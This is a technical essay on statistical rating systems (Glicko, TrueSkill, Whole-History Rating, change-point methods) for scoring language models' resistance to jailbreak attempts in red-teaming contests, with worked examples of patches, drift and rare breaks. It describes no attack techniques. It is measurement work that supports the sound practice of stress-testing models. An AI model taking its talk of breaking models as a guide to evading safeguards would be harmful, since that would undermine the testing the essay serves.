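Voters can change too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined a public log of 1.8 million Chatbot Arena battles from April 2023 to August 2024. To tell whether people were becoming more critical or the models were getting worse, they kept only the 1,260,967 votes in which both models were fixed versions, meaning dated releases or models with published weights.

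In Chen and colleagues' account, a voter chooses "both are bad" when even the better answer falls below the voter's standard. The share of such votes can rise because the standard rises, because voters notice more flaws, or because the answers get worse. They compared votes on the same pair of models over time, so any change had to come from the voters, the prompts or the way the site served the models.

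| Comparison | Rise in "both are bad" votes per month |
|---|---|
| Same pair of models | 1.71 points |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 points |
| Same voter judging the same pair | 2.30 points |
| Voters' first recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 points |

These increases are large relative to the average share of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The share also rose within the same voters, and a changing pool of voters can't explain that rise. Voters who arrived later were also stricter from their first vote.

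Harder prompts were another possible explanation, but controlling for language, subject and difficulty reduced the main estimate only to 1.63 points a month. For models whose answers stayed the same length, which suggests that nobody changed their settings, the rise was 1.16 points. The log does not contain the prompts, so these controls could have missed some change in their content. The log also records voters by network address, which several people may share.

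The comparison between models was much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner had a trend of 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13, though in 2023 it had fallen as much as 9.4 points below its starting level.

Stricter voters can change the ratings even when the order is stable. Chen and colleagues' own Bradley-Terry ratings count "both are bad" as half a win for each side, so more of these votes pull every result towards 50%. The share of votes that picked a winner fell from roughly 71% to 56% in 2024. If the stronger model won about two-thirds of the votes that picked a winner throughout, its measured lead would have shrunk from about 83 points to 65, even if neither model changed.

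Chen and colleagues also tested whether unchanged models could serve as anchors. Of 18 unchanged models with many votes, 17 showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include it and subtracted that drift from its results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Most of the drift was therefore common to all the models, and a group of unchanged models was enough to measure it.

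### From voters to attackers

A red-teaming contest can use the same design, with unchanged models as anchors. Tracking the same attackers over time separates learning from changes in who is attacking, and comparing several anchors can show how much of the drift all targets share. The correction should use logits, because one extra logit of skill raises a 2.9% break rate by 4.7 percentage points but a 0.5% rate by 0.9.

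The stability of the chat ranking is less likely to carry over to attack contests. A stricter voter applies the same standard to both answers, so the strictness largely cancels out. An attack involves only one model, and its result depends on the attacker's skill at the time. Suppose two models both have a robustness of 3.5, and a group of attackers improves from skill 0 to skill 1 halfway through a contest. If they attack the first model only before the improvement and the second only after it, the break rates will be 2.9% and 7.6%. A static fit assigns the attackers a single skill level, so it rates the second model 174 points lower than the first. The comparison would have been fair if the attackers had divided their attempts between the models in the same way throughout.

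Attackers may also learn tricks that work on one model but not on others, and applying the same correction to every model would miss that kind of learning. It could also make an anchor unreliable. If an unchanged model stays in a contest for a year, attackers become familiar with it and may share successful attacks, so its break rate could rise faster than their general skill. Several anchors, including some that attackers have rarely seen, would be safer than one.

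### When a static fit is right

The best argument for a static fit is that it keeps getting more precise. Chatbot Arena points out that such a batch fit converges to the true ratings if fixed true ratings exist. For a model with a 2% break rate and attackers of known skill, the standard error is about 0.07 logits after 10,000 attempts and 0.02 after 100,000. An Elo rating with η = 0.05 keeps fluctuating by about 0.16 logits however long the contest lasts. Unlike Elo, the static fit also doesn't depend on the order of games, so two organisers with the same data will get the same ratings.

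Treating a model as unchanging can even be the better choice when the model changes only slightly. If a model becomes 0.1 logits more robust halfway through the record, the pooled rating is about 0.05 logits below its current robustness, which is much less than the noise in Elo. But the patch from 2% to 1% raises robustness by 0.7 logits and leaves the pooled rating about 0.4 logits too low.

A static fit therefore works when each model version is fixed, the mix of tasks is stable, and the attackers either change little in skill or attack all the models throughout. Giving each release its own rating, as LMSYS did with GPT-4, deals with announced model changes. To look for unannounced ones, an organiser can fit the early and late halves of the record separately and compare the results. This comparison can't detect progress that attackers and models share, because detecting that requires an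 anchor.

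## Glicko and TrueSkill: ratings that carry their own uncertainty

Glicko and TrueSkill give each participant a rating and a measure of how uncertain that rating is. Mark Glickman, a statistician, created Glicko for chess in 1995 and later extended it as Glicko-2. Microsoft developed TrueSkill to match players on its Xbox network. In all three systems, the more uncertain a rating is, the further the next result moves it. A scoreboard built this way can adjust ratings quickly for new or recently changed models and slowly for models with long, stable records, whereas a fixed step or a static fit cannot do both.

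### The rating deviation

Glicko describes a player's strength with a normal distribution. The mean is the rating, r, and the standard deviation is the rating deviation, RD. Both are in points on the chess scale. The 95% interval is r ± 1.96 × RD, so a player with a rating of 1500 and an RD of 50 has an interval of 1402 to 1598. New players usually start at 1500 with an RD of 350, which gives an interval of 814 to 2186.

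Glicko divides time into rating periods, which can last anything from minutes to months. Between periods, every player's deviation grows, including those who did not play:

RD_new = min(√(RD² + c²), 350)

Glicko assumes that the variance of a player's true strength grows by c² in each period. One way to choose c is to decide how long an old rating takes to become worthless. If an RD of 50 should return to 350 after 100 idle periods, then c = √((350² − 50²)/100), or about 34.6.

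Organisations use different starting RDs and values of c. The world body for correspondence chess uses 250 and 25, according to its *Rating formulae for ICCF system 2025* (2025). It also stops an idle player's RD from growing past 120, a limit that a player with an RD of 50 would reach after about 20 periods. A low cap makes sense for chess players, whose strength rarely changes much during a break, but it would be harder to defend for AI models, which a developer can retrain in that time.

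### The update

To rate an AI model with Glicko, we can treat each attempt as a game that the model wins if it resists the attack. Let s_j be 1 if attempt j fails and 0 if it is a break, and let r_j and RD_j be the attacker's rating and deviation. The constant q = ln 10/400, about 0.00576, converts points to logits. The formulas, which Glickman, Hennessy and Bent set out in *A Comparison of Rating Systems for Competitive Women's Beach Volleyball*, are:

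- g(RD) = 1 / √(1 + 3q²RD²/π²)
- E_j = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g(RD_j)(r − r_j)/400))
- 1/d² = q² Σ g(RD_j)² E_j(1 − E_j)
- new RD² = 1 / (1/RD² + 1/d²)
- new r = r + q × (new RD²) × Σ g(RD_j)(s_j − E_j)

E_j is the predicted probability that the model resists. 1/d² measures how much information the period's results provide, and adding it to 1/RD² makes the deviation smaller. The last line moves the rating in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted results. Glicko updates the attackers the same way, using everyone's ratings from the start of the period.

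The factor g(RD_j) reduces the weight of results against opponents whose ratings are uncertain. It is 0.996 for an opponent with an RD of 30, 0.95 for an RD of 100 and 0.67 for an RD of 350. It also pulls the prediction towards 50%, since a newcomer may be much better or worse than the starting rating.

This only partly protects a scoreboard against untested attackers. Suppose a new model's only opponent is a new attacker, who makes 100 attempts and succeeds half the time. Glicko reduces the model's RD from 350 to about 51. But those results show only that the two are about equal. Both could be strong or both weak, so the model's true deviation can't be less than 350/√2, or about 247. Glicko makes this error because it treats the attacker's unknown skill as a new, independent uncertainty in each attempt. Glickman and colleagues warn that rating algorithms of this kind are only approximate,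 because they don't use all the information in the results.

### How uncertainty sets the rate of forgetting

The larger a player's rating deviation, the more the next result changes their rating. The table shows the effect of one win against an equally rated opponent whose rating is known exactly.

| RD before the game | Points gained | Elo K with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 175 | 350 |
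| 200 | 86 | 173 |
| 100 | 27 | 53 |
| 50 | 7 | 14 |
| 30 | 3 | 5 |

Elo's usual chess K values of 16 and 32 therefore suit players with an RD between about 50 and 80. They are far too small for a newcomer and too large for a player with a long, stable record.

Glicko gives old results less weight by increasing a rating's variance over time. If c is 34.6, one idle period raises the variance of a player with an RD of 50 from 2,500 to 3,700. The old results then have about 68% of their previous weight relative to new ones. If c were zero, the RD would keep shrinking and the rating would eventually stop responding to new results, as in a static fit.

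When people attack a model steadily, the growth and shrinkage of its rating's variance balance. Suppose the model's robustness takes a random step of typical size w logits per attempt, and c allows for exactly this change. The variance then settles at about w/√(p(1 − p)) squared logits, where p is the break rate, and each attempt moves the rating by the variance times the prediction error. This variance equals the best fixed step for RedTeam Arena's rule. Glicko reaches it automatically, while extended Elo would need a separate η for each model. With Glicko, a rating error takes about three times as long to halve for a model with a 2.8% break rate as for one with a 50% break rate, compared with nine times as long under a single fixed step.

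### Why rare breaks need so many games

Glicko can't create information that the results don't contain. Each attempt adds q²g²p(1 − p) to 1/RD², so the number of attempts needed to bring a new model's RD from 350 down to 50 is

n = (1/50² − 1/350²) / (q²g²p(1 − p))

Against well-rated attackers, each with an RD of 30, this gives:

| Break rate | Attempts needed | Expected breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48 | 24 |
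| 10% | 133 | 13 |
| 2.8% | 440 | 12 |
| 0.5% | 2,400 | 12 |

When breaks are rare, the standard error in logits is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of breaks. An RD of 50 points is 0.29 logits, so reaching it takes about 12 breaks. To rate 20 models this precisely, an organiser who expects break rates near 0.5% will need about 2,400 attempts per model, or 48,000 in total.

The calculation assumes that the predicted break rate is right, which is not true of a new model. Suppose attackers rated 1500 make 48 attempts on a new model in one rating period. The model also starts at 1500, so Glicko predicts a 50% break rate and reduces the RD to 50. If the true break rate is 2.8%, the model's true rating is 2116, but the update gives it about 1823 on average, with an interval of 1725 to 1921. The interval is too narrow because the formula uses the incorrect predicted break rate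 to calculate how much information the attempts provide. Organisers can reduce the problem by updating after every few attempts, or by starting a new model near the ratings of similar models.

Glickman and colleagues tested four rating systems on beach volleyball, and all four overstated the favourite's chance of winning when the rating gap was large. This is another reason for caution about lopsided contests. A model with a 2.8% break rate is rated 616 points above its attackers, so its rating depends on the part of the curve where the gap is large.

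### A quiet month, then a patch

Suppose a model has a rating of 2116 and an RD of 50, and all its attackers have well-established ratings of 1500. The interval for its break rate is then 1.6% to 4.8%. Rating periods last a week, and c is about 17 points (c² = 300).

Nobody attacks the model for four weeks. Its rating stays at 2116, but its RD grows to √(2,500 + 4 × 300), or 61, and the interval for the break rate widens to between 1.4% and 5.4%.

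The developer then releases a patch that makes the model one logit more robust. Its true break rate falls to 1.05% and its true rating rises to 2290. Attackers make 200 attempts a week after the patch. The table compares ordinary Glicko with a version in which the organisers raise the model's RD to 200 on the day of the patch. It assumes each week has the average number of breaks.

| Weeks after the patch | Ordinary Glicko | RD raised to 200 |
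|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2116 ± 119 | 2116 ± 392 |
| 1 | 2161 ± 92 | 2214 ± 137 |
| 2 | 2185 ± 84 | 2236 ± 113 |
| 4 | 2214 ± 79 | 2256 ± 96 |

Under ordinary Glicko, the interval gets narrower every week but excludes the true rating of 2290 until the fourth week. Raising the deviation makes the first week's correction more than twice as large and keeps the true rating inside the interval throughout. The rating is still too low after a month because 800 attempts on such a robust model produce only about eight breaks.

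The same settings work well for gradual change. Once the model's RD has settled at about 34, each week's results close about a fifth of any gap between its rating and its true strength, so the rating trails a steady trend by almost four weeks' worth of change. If the model became 10 points weaker each week, its rating would be about 38 points too high, which is well within the interval of ±66. A 174-point patch changes the model's strength overnight by as much as that trend would in more than four months.

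Organisers can base the new RD on earlier patches. If those typically moved a model by 174 points, the new RD should be √(61² + 174²), or 184. An extension of Glicko called *glicko boost* already increases a player's RD after exceptional results. A known patch date is a better trigger because organisers can raise the RD before any misleading results come in.

Raising the patched model's rating deviation (RD) also helps assign the rating change to the model rather than to its attackers. In Extended Elo, an attacker's rating moves as far as the patched model's. In Glicko, the rating of an attacker with an RD of 30 moves about a quarter as far as that of a model with an RD of 61, and 2% to 3% as far as that of a model with an RD of 200.

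The main drawback is that developers may have an incentive not to announce patches. Some leaderboards rank participants by the lower end of their intervals, so that nobody reaches the top through a few lucky results. On such a leaderboard, announcing the patch would immediately cut the model's score from 1997 to 1724. If the developer didn't announce it, the organisers would be left with the slower correction. Ranking by the rating itself and showing the interval next to it would remove the incentive to keep patches secret.

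### Glicko-2 and surprising results

Glicko-2 is designed to detect sudden changes in a player's strength from the results. Glickman (2001) explained in *Dynamic paired comparison models with stochastic variances* that models with a fixed drift variance do not allow for such changes. Glicko-2 therefore replaces c with a volatility, σ, that is specific to each player and can change over time. When results are inconsistent with a player's rating, the volatility rises, so the rating changes more than usual and its uncertainty can grow.

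The calculation uses logits. Let φ be the player's deviation and define two quantities from the period's games:

- V = 1 / Σ g²E(1 − E), the variance of an estimate based on those games alone
- Δ = V Σ g(s − E), the change in rating that those games alone would suggest

The new volatility, σ′, is the solution of this equation, where x = ln σ′²:

(x − ln σ²)/τ² = e^x(Δ² − φ² − V − e^x) / (2(φ² + V + e^x)²)

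The right-hand side is positive, and the volatility rises, when Δ² exceeds the combined variance from the player's uncertainty, the noise in the games and the assumed drift. The constant τ, usually between 0.3 and 1.2, limits how much the volatility can change in one update. Glicko-2 then adds σ′² to the player's variance and updates the rating much as Glicko does. Because the variance is added first, the surprising games that raised the volatility also move the rating more.

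For robust models, this mechanism reacts too little to ordinary patches. In the example above, with τ = 0.5 and a starting volatility of 17 points a week, the first 200 attempts after the patch raise the volatility by about 0.1%. Even a week with no breaks would raise it by only 0.5%. If the patch had instead made the model one logit weaker, the volatility would have risen by 1.5%.

A much larger change has the opposite problem, because the update overshoots. If the break rate jumped to 20%, the week would have 40 breaks instead of the expected 5.6, and the volatility would rise from 17 to about 118 points. The update extrapolates from the slope of the curve at 2.8%, so it would lower the rating so far that the predicted break rate became 78%. Ordinary Glicko would have reached 27%, much closer to the actual 20%. Smaller batches would reduce the overshoot, but they also make it harder to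 recognise a surprising run, since a single unexpected break raises the volatility by less than 0.1%. Some sites don't use batches at all, and *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2* criticises the chess site Lichess for rating games one at a time.

The volleyball data offer little support for the extra complexity of Glicko-2. Glickman and colleagues fitted each system to 10,814 matches from 2007 to 2014, and the best value of τ² for Glicko-2 was 0.000177, which makes the volatility almost constant. They then used the final rankings to predict 783 matches in 2015. Elo mispredicted 270 of them, Glicko 257 and Glicko-2 254. Sudden changes in strength may be more common among AI models because they are patched, but an organiser who knows the patch dates has less need to infer those changes.

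Stephenson's system, a relative of Glicko that gives players a small rating bonus for competing, was the most accurate of the four in that test. The bonus may work because improving teams compete more often. A similar term could represent attackers who learn through practice, whereas Glicko's growing variance allows for change but doesn't predict its direction. Glickman and colleagues note that players could exploit this bonus by competing as often as possible.

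### TrueSkill

TrueSkill also represents skill as a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In *TrueSkill(TM)*, Herbrich, Minka and Graepel describe the system as a generalisation of Elo that can handle draws, teams and any number of competitors. It assumes that a player's performance in each game is their skill plus random noise with standard deviation β, and that the better performance wins. Players normally start with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, and β is 25/6.

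For a game between two players without a draw, the update begins with D = √(2β² + σ_w² + σ_l²) and t = (μ_w − μ_l)/D, where w is the winner and l the loser. Then:

- the winner's μ rises by (σ_w²/D) × v(t)
- the loser's μ falls by (σ_l²/D) × v(t)
- each player's σ² is multiplied by 1 − (σ²/D²) × w(t)

Here v(t) = N(t)/Φ(t) and w(t) = v(t)(v(t) + t), where N is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative probability. When two new players meet, the winner's μ rises to 29.2, the loser's falls to 20.8, and both deviations shrink from 8.3 to 7.2. The value of v(t) is larger when the result is more surprising. For a model with a predicted break rate of 2.8%, v(t) is 0.07 when an attack fails and 2.29 when it succeeds, so a break moves the ratings about 35 times as far.

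Before each game, TrueSkill adds a small variance, γ², to allow for drift. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) writes out this step. With the usual γ of 25/300, the deviation of a player in even games can't settle below about 0.8, so the rating can always change.

The usual software adds this variance only to the players in the current game. A model's interval therefore does not widen during a month without attacks, and a model attacked 1,000 times a week gets ten times as much added variance for drift as one attacked 100 times. That is reasonable for players who improve with practice, but developers patch models on their own schedule, so Glicko's method of adding variance over time makes more sense for models.

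TrueSkill's rule for teams could also be useful in red teaming. It adds teammates' skills, as Dehpanah, Ghori and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Evaluation of Rating Systems in Team-based Battle Royale Games*. A model and a target phrase could therefore form a team, much as in Extended Elo. After a surprising result, the rating of the member with the larger variance would change more, so an organiser could protect the ratings of well-tested phrases by increasing a patched model's variance.

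The normal curve and Glicko's logistic curve give different predictions for rare breaks. Suppose average attackers break a weak model in 20% of attempts and a robust model in 2.8%, and an expert breaks the weak model in 50%. The logistic curve predicts that the expert will break the robust model in about 10% of attempts, while the normal curve predicts 14%. Only results from experts attacking robust models can show which prediction is more accurate.

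### Intervals that depend on the wrong drift

The intervals in Glicko and TrueSkill are correct only if the assumed drift variance is correct. The table uses the same example as before, a model with a break rate near 2.8% that receives 200 attempts a week. It shows what happens in the long run if the model's true rating takes random steps that are typically larger or smaller than the organisers assumed.

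| Assumed weekly step | True weekly step | Reported RD | Actual typical error | Share of 95% intervals that include the true rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 17 | 34 | 34 | 95% |
| 17 | 52 | 34 | 72 | 64% |
| 52 | 17 | 52 | 44 | 98% |

In the second row, the reported RD does not reveal the problem, because Glicko calculates it from the assumed drift and the predicted break rates, without checking whether past errors were as large as the RD implied. Overestimating the drift is the safer mistake for a safety rating, because it makes the ratings somewhat noisier but does not make the intervals too narrow.

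If a model changes only in occasional patches, an average drift variance makes the intervals too wide before a patch and too narrow after it. Even if 95% of the intervals contained the true rating over a year, the misses would cluster in the weeks after a patch, when buyers are most likely to look at the rating. The intervals also leave out the common shift, which only an anchor can reveal.

Organisers can choose the drift variance by testing which value best predicts later results. Glickman and colleagues did this for volleyball and obtained c = 27.7 points per three-month period. Maitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) report in *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System* that most rating systems instead rely on conventional settings. They tested 12 combinations of step sizes and thresholds for Elo on 4.6 million games of Ludo, a dice game. The largest steps were more than three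 times the smallest, but the F1 score, a measure of predictive accuracy from 0 to 1, only ranged from 0.548 to 0.554. Ludo involves a lot of luck, which makes good settings hard to identify. They are similarly hard to identify for robust models, because nearly every reasonable setting predicts that the next attack will fail.

A more direct check is to count how often new results fall outside their 95% predicted range, which has to include both the uncertainty in the rating and the randomness of the attempts. If a model's weekly number of breaks falls outside that range much more than 5% of the time, the model's assumed drift is probably too small.

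### Current uses with language models

*SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025), by Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, used TrueSkill to rank six language models by ability. The models wrote programming questions for one another over 50 rounds. To answer a question, a model had to predict what a piece of code would output, so a computer could check the answers. Each round counted as a game between every pair of models. The model that answered more reliably won, unless the two success rates differed by less than 0.05, which made the game a draw. All the models began with the standard μ of 25 and σ of 25/3, and the ranking eventually stabilized.

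Gould and colleagues don't mention drift variance in their description of the ranking method. SKATE was a single tournament between existing models, so there was little reason to allow for changes in their skill. There would be more reason if the tournament were repeated over a year with the same model names, because the companies might update the models during that time.

In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) compared 72 ranking methods on 20 language models that each attempted the same mathematics problems 80 times. Their software library treats Elo and TrueSkill as methods that process a stream of matches, but the comparison assumes that the repeated attempts come from an unchanging model. Most methods ranked the models in nearly the same order as average accuracy did. The choice of rating system therefore matters little for fixed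 models with plenty of data, but the comparison did not test how well the methods track a model that changes.

Neither project measures resistance to jailbreaks. RedTeam Arena did rate resistance to attack, but its published formula has no rating deviation that organisers could increase after a patch.

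## Whole-History Rating and TrueSkill Through Time: revising past ratings with later results

Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill use each result once, when it arrives. Whole-History Rating and TrueSkill Through Time keep all the results and use later ones to revise earlier ratings. Each gives a player a curve of skill over time instead of a single number. In a red-teaming contest, such a curve could show how robust a model was in each week, using evidence from the entire contest. But both systems assume that strength changes gradually, so they spread the sudden change from a patch over the time before and after it.

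### What a later result can correct

Suppose three players whose skills never change play three games. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Each has one win and one loss, so the results give no reason to rate one above another. Landfried and Mocskos (2025), in *TrueSkill Through Time*, ran this example with every player starting at 0. Ordinary TrueSkill rated A at −2.69 and B at 0.06. On their scale, a gap of 1 means the higher-rated player has a 76% chance of winning, so this gap would give B about a 97% chance of beating A if the ratings were exact. TrueSkill Through Time rated all three players at 0 and reduced the standard deviation of A's final rating from 3.8 to 2.4.

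The error arises because TrueSkill stores a separate mean and deviation for each player and discards the connections between players. If A beats B and B then beats C, B's win is also evidence that A is strong, but TrueSkill cannot use it to update A's rating.

*Whole-History Rating* describes the same fault in other systems that update after each game. In a red-teaming contest, the fault would affect new models that only new attackers have tried. In the earlier Glicko example, a new attacker broke a new model in half of 100 attempts, which left both near 1500. If the attacker then earns a rating of 1800 against well-established models, the new model must be near 1800 too. Glicko raises only the attacker's rating, while a fit to the whole record raises both.

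### Whole-History Rating

Whole-History Rating applies the Bradley-Terry formula on each date and assumes that a player's rating r, in logits, follows a random walk:

r(t₂) − r(t₁) ~ N(0, w²|t₂ − t₁|)

The change between two dates has a normal distribution with mean zero, and its variance is proportional to the time between them. Setting w to zero gives the static fit. The system looks for the curves that maximise

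Σ ln P(result) − Σ (r(t₂) − r(t₁))² / (2w²|t₂ − t₁|)

The first sum covers all games. The second covers each player's consecutive playing days and penalises large jumps in rating between them. An imaginary win and an imaginary loss against a player rated 0 stop an unbeaten player's rating from rising without limit. At the maximum, the pull towards the ratings on neighbouring days balances the upward push from winning more games than expected that day.

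The fitting has three steps:

1. Give each player one rating for every day on which they played.
2. Hold all other players' ratings fixed and update one player's whole curve with Newton's method, which uses the slope and curvature of the function to estimate where its peak lies.
3. Repeat this for every player, then keep cycling through the players until the ratings stop changing.

Adjusting one day at a time would be very slow, because ratings on neighbouring days have to move together. Updating the whole curve at once takes little computation, because each day's rating depends directly only on the playing days just before and after it. Coulom fitted 10.8 million games between 213,426 players on KGS, an online Go server, in about seven minutes on a single processor core. After a new game, the software can update just the two players' curves in less than a thousandth of a second and leave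 the full cycle for later.

The curvature at the peak also gives the rating interval. Coulom calculates the interval for one player at a time and treats the opponents' ratings as exact, so it would still be too narrow for a model that only newcomers have attacked.

### TrueSkill Through Time

*TrueSkill Through Time* (Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues, 2008) fitted a model to about 3.5 million chess games played from 1850 to 2006. The model gave each of the 206,059 players one skill value per year and assumed that skill followed a random walk from year to year.

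TrueSkill Through Time starts like ordinary TrueSkill, moving forward through the years, but also stores what each game contributed to each player's rating. When it returns to a game, it removes the old contribution before adding a new one, so no result counts twice. It repeats this within each year until the order of games no longer matters. It then works backwards, so that each year's ratings also reflect the years that followed. It alternates between forward and backward passes until the ratings settle.

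The best-fitting drift was 60 points a year, on a scale where new players start at 1200 with a standard deviation of 400. Models that assumed constant skill, or no connection between a player's skill in different years, fitted worse. The uncertainty in Bobby Fischer's estimated skill grows during his 20 years away from chess and shrinks again towards his 1992 rematch with Boris Spassky.

Dangauthier and colleagues measured the fit by log-evidence, the logarithm of the probability a model gives to the whole record. Their model scored −3.95 million, compared with −4.23 million for a forecast that gave every game the same chances. These totals are hard to interpret because, if 30.3% of games were draws, as they report, such a constant forecast should score about −3.84 million, which is better than both. The paper mentions leakage from approximate inference. It gives no score for ordinary TrueSkill,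 so it doesn't show how much the backward passes helped.

The chess curves suggest that top players have improved since the 1980s. Rod Edwards, who created another historical chess rating, had pointed out that if two equal players play only each other and improve together, their results can't show it. Dangauthier and colleagues reply that shared progress may become detectable when there are many players and knowledge spreads unevenly. Results can then show who improved first, but not how much all players improved together. The random walk determines that shared change by favoring the smallest changes in rating, which keeps the average continuing player's rating roughly level.

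### Filtering and smoothing

Statisticians call an estimate of current strength from past results filtering, and an estimate of past strength from the whole record smoothing. If x_k is a player's skill at match k and y_1, …, y_K are the results, then

- filtering gives P(x_k | y_1, …, y_k)
- smoothing gives P(x_k | y_1, …, y_K)

In *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating*, Duffield, Power and Rimella (2023) recommend filtering for decisions during a competition and smoothing for judging its history. They applied both to Tottenham's football results from 2011 to 2023. The filtered rating reacted strongly to individual matches. Both ratings declined towards the end of Mauricio Pochettino's time as manager, but the smoothed one declined more gently.

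A live safety rating should use filtering, since a buyer choosing a model in April can't know the results from June. Tests of a leaderboard's predictions should also use filtering, because a smoothed rating for April already includes the later results it is meant to predict. After a contest, smoothing gives better final ratings. It could help judge a model that entered late, as o3 did in the 2025 Agent Red Teaming Challenge, because it estimates each attacker's skill on the date of each attempt. This works only if those attackers were also attacking models that had not changed.

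No results follow the latest match, so exact filtering and exact smoothing give the same answer there. Whole-History Rating can still improve current ratings because Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill are only approximate filters. Refitting the record recovers the connections they discard, as in the example with three players. The method used by Duffield and colleagues revises past ratings in a single backward pass that starts from the filter's final ratings, so it leaves current ratings unchanged.

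If a scoreboard shows smoothed curves, its past ratings will keep changing, so organisers should preserve the ratings they originally published and label the revised ones. Alternatively, they could use fixed-lag smoothing, which revises only recent ratings, such as those from the last month.

Smoothed curves can also be confusing during periods without results. In *Whole History Rating*, on a Go forum, prokofiev asked why Coulom's graph showed the program CrazyStone improving while it was not playing. This happens because a random walk between two known ratings follows a straight line on average. If nobody attacks a model for eight weeks and it then proves much more robust, the smoothed curve rises steadily through the gap, even if the developer patched the model on a single day. The uncertainty interval is widest near the middle of the gap, where the drift adds half as much variance as it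 would to a filtered rating on the same date.

### How smoothing blurs a patch

In the previous section's example, a model had a rating of 2116 and a break rate of 2.8%. Attackers rated 1500 made 200 attempts a week, and the assumed drift was about 17 points a week. A patch then raised the model's true rating to 2290. The table shows the average effect if the attacks continue without interruption and the record covers a long period both before and after the patch.

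| Week | True rating | Filtered rating | Smoothed rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth before the patch | 2116 | 2116 | 2149 |
| Last before the patch | 2116 | 2116 | 2181 |
| First after the patch | 2290 | 2139 | 2197 |
| Fourth after the patch | 2290 | 2189 | 2231 |
| Eighth after the patch | 2290 | 2230 | 2258 |

The smoothed curve starts to rise weeks before the patch and increases by only 16 points across the patch date, when the true rating jumped by 174. The smoothed rating is closer to the true rating than the filtered rating is after the patch, but it overstates the model's robustness before the patch. Its 95% interval for the last week before the patch is about 2181 ± 54, which excludes the true rating of 2116.

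This happens because the penalty for a rating change grows with the square of its size. One jump of 174 points carries ten times the total penalty of ten jumps of 17.4 points. The fit therefore spreads the change over many small steps, even though one large jump would better predict the results around the patch.

If organisers know the patch date, they can remove the penalty between the last result before it and the first result after it. The model then has two separate curves, which would on average be flat at 2116 and 2290, while the attackers' curves remain continuous. Organisers could also keep the penalty but allow much more drift on that date. Duffield and colleagues suggest something similar for sport, with different drift rates during and between seasons.

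### Finding a change point

When nobody has announced a patch, organisers can look for a change point, a date on which ratings jump. Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, divide the record into periods and give each period its own constant Bradley-Terry ratings. They choose the division that minimises

Σ (−ln likelihood of each period) + γ × (number of periods)

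The penalty γ keeps the method from treating every lucky streak as a change. Dynamic programming compares the possible divisions without fitting each complete division separately. Results from before a change don't affect the ratings after it, so the method doesn't smooth out the jump.

Rare breaks make change points hard to find. Suppose γ is 5, so a new period is added only if it makes the results about 150 times more likely. If the record before the patch is long, detecting a fall in the break rate from 2.8% to 1.05% would take about 680 further attempts on average, including only about seven breaks. Detecting the same change in log-odds from 50% to 27% would take about 45 attempts. Li and colleagues' bound on the error in locating several change points also grows when wins are rare. It scales with the inverse fourth power of the smallest possible win probability, so halving that probability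 makes the bound 16 times larger.

The method refits every player's rating in each new period, which is wasteful if only one model has changed. It also assumes that skill is constant between change points, whereas attackers learn gradually. A contest would do better to treat each attacker's skill as a random walk and give each model its own change points. If every model's break rate jumps on the same day, organisers should first check whether the judge changed or attackers shared a new trick.

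### Which rule predicts best

Coulom tuned six rating methods on 726,648 Go games and tested them on 2.3 million later ones. The table shows how often each method predicted the winner.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Elo | 55.12% |
| Glicko | 55.52% |
| TrueSkill | 55.54% |
| Static Bradley-Terry | 55.67% |
| Bradley-Terry with fading weights | 55.70% |
| Whole-History Rating | 55.79% |

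Whole-History Rating correctly predicted about 6,000 more games than TrueSkill, out of 2.3 million. Its lead over the fit with fading weights was 0.095 percentage points, just above Coulom's 95% confidence threshold of 0.091. Prediction rates were low partly because the server matched players with similar ratings.

The static fit did better than Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill, even though many players were beginners who improved a great deal. In this test, using the whole record helped more than allowing for change. Coulom suggests that experienced players outnumbered the beginners, which is consistent with the slow drift that worked best for Whole-History Rating, about 71 points a year.

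Fading weights, which multiply each game's influence by e^(−age/τ), predicted almost as well, but they make a player's uncertainty grow exponentially during a break, so the rating can jump when play resumes. With the best settings from Coulom's test, and ignoring the prior, a deviation of 50 points would grow to about 610 after 2,000 idle days, compared with 175 under the random walk.

Tang and colleagues compared Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill on their eight data sets using log loss, the measure of error that Extended Elo's updates reduce. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time gives a loss of 0.693. TrueSkill had the lowest loss on four data sets, Glicko on three and Elo on one. In chess, the losses were 0.631 for TrueSkill, 0.635 for Glicko and 0.639 for Elo. On Chatbot Arena votes, all three were between 0.660 and 0.661.

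This is weak evidence about forgetting. Tang and colleagues used a version of Elo whose step shrinks over time, and their formulas for Glicko and TrueSkill never add variance for drift. All three methods therefore respond less and less to new results. They also didn't test a smoothing system.

Duffield and colleagues tested systems that allow for drift. They used three years of results to choose the settings and the following year to test the predictions. In women's tennis, Elo and Glicko both had a log loss of 0.636, and the best alternative scored 0.635. The gains were larger in sports with draws. The best alternative reduced the loss from 0.973 to 0.961 in English football and from 1.001 to 0.972 in chess. Using the number of goals as well as the winner reduced the football loss further, to 0.950. TrueSkill2, a more elaborate method, did worse than Elo and Glicko in tennis, with a loss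 of 0.668, probably because the procedure for choosing its settings missed the best values.

In *Skill Issues*, Bober-Irizar, Dua and McGuinness (2024) tested rating systems on 9,929 professional matches of the shooting game Counter-Strike. After training on 2,000 randomly chosen matches, Glicko-2 predicted 62.6% of the test matches correctly, Elo 62.3% and TrueSkill 62.2%. Comparing the teams' win rates was right 61.9% of the time. They split the matches at random and did not train in date order, so the study can't show which system follows changing skill best.

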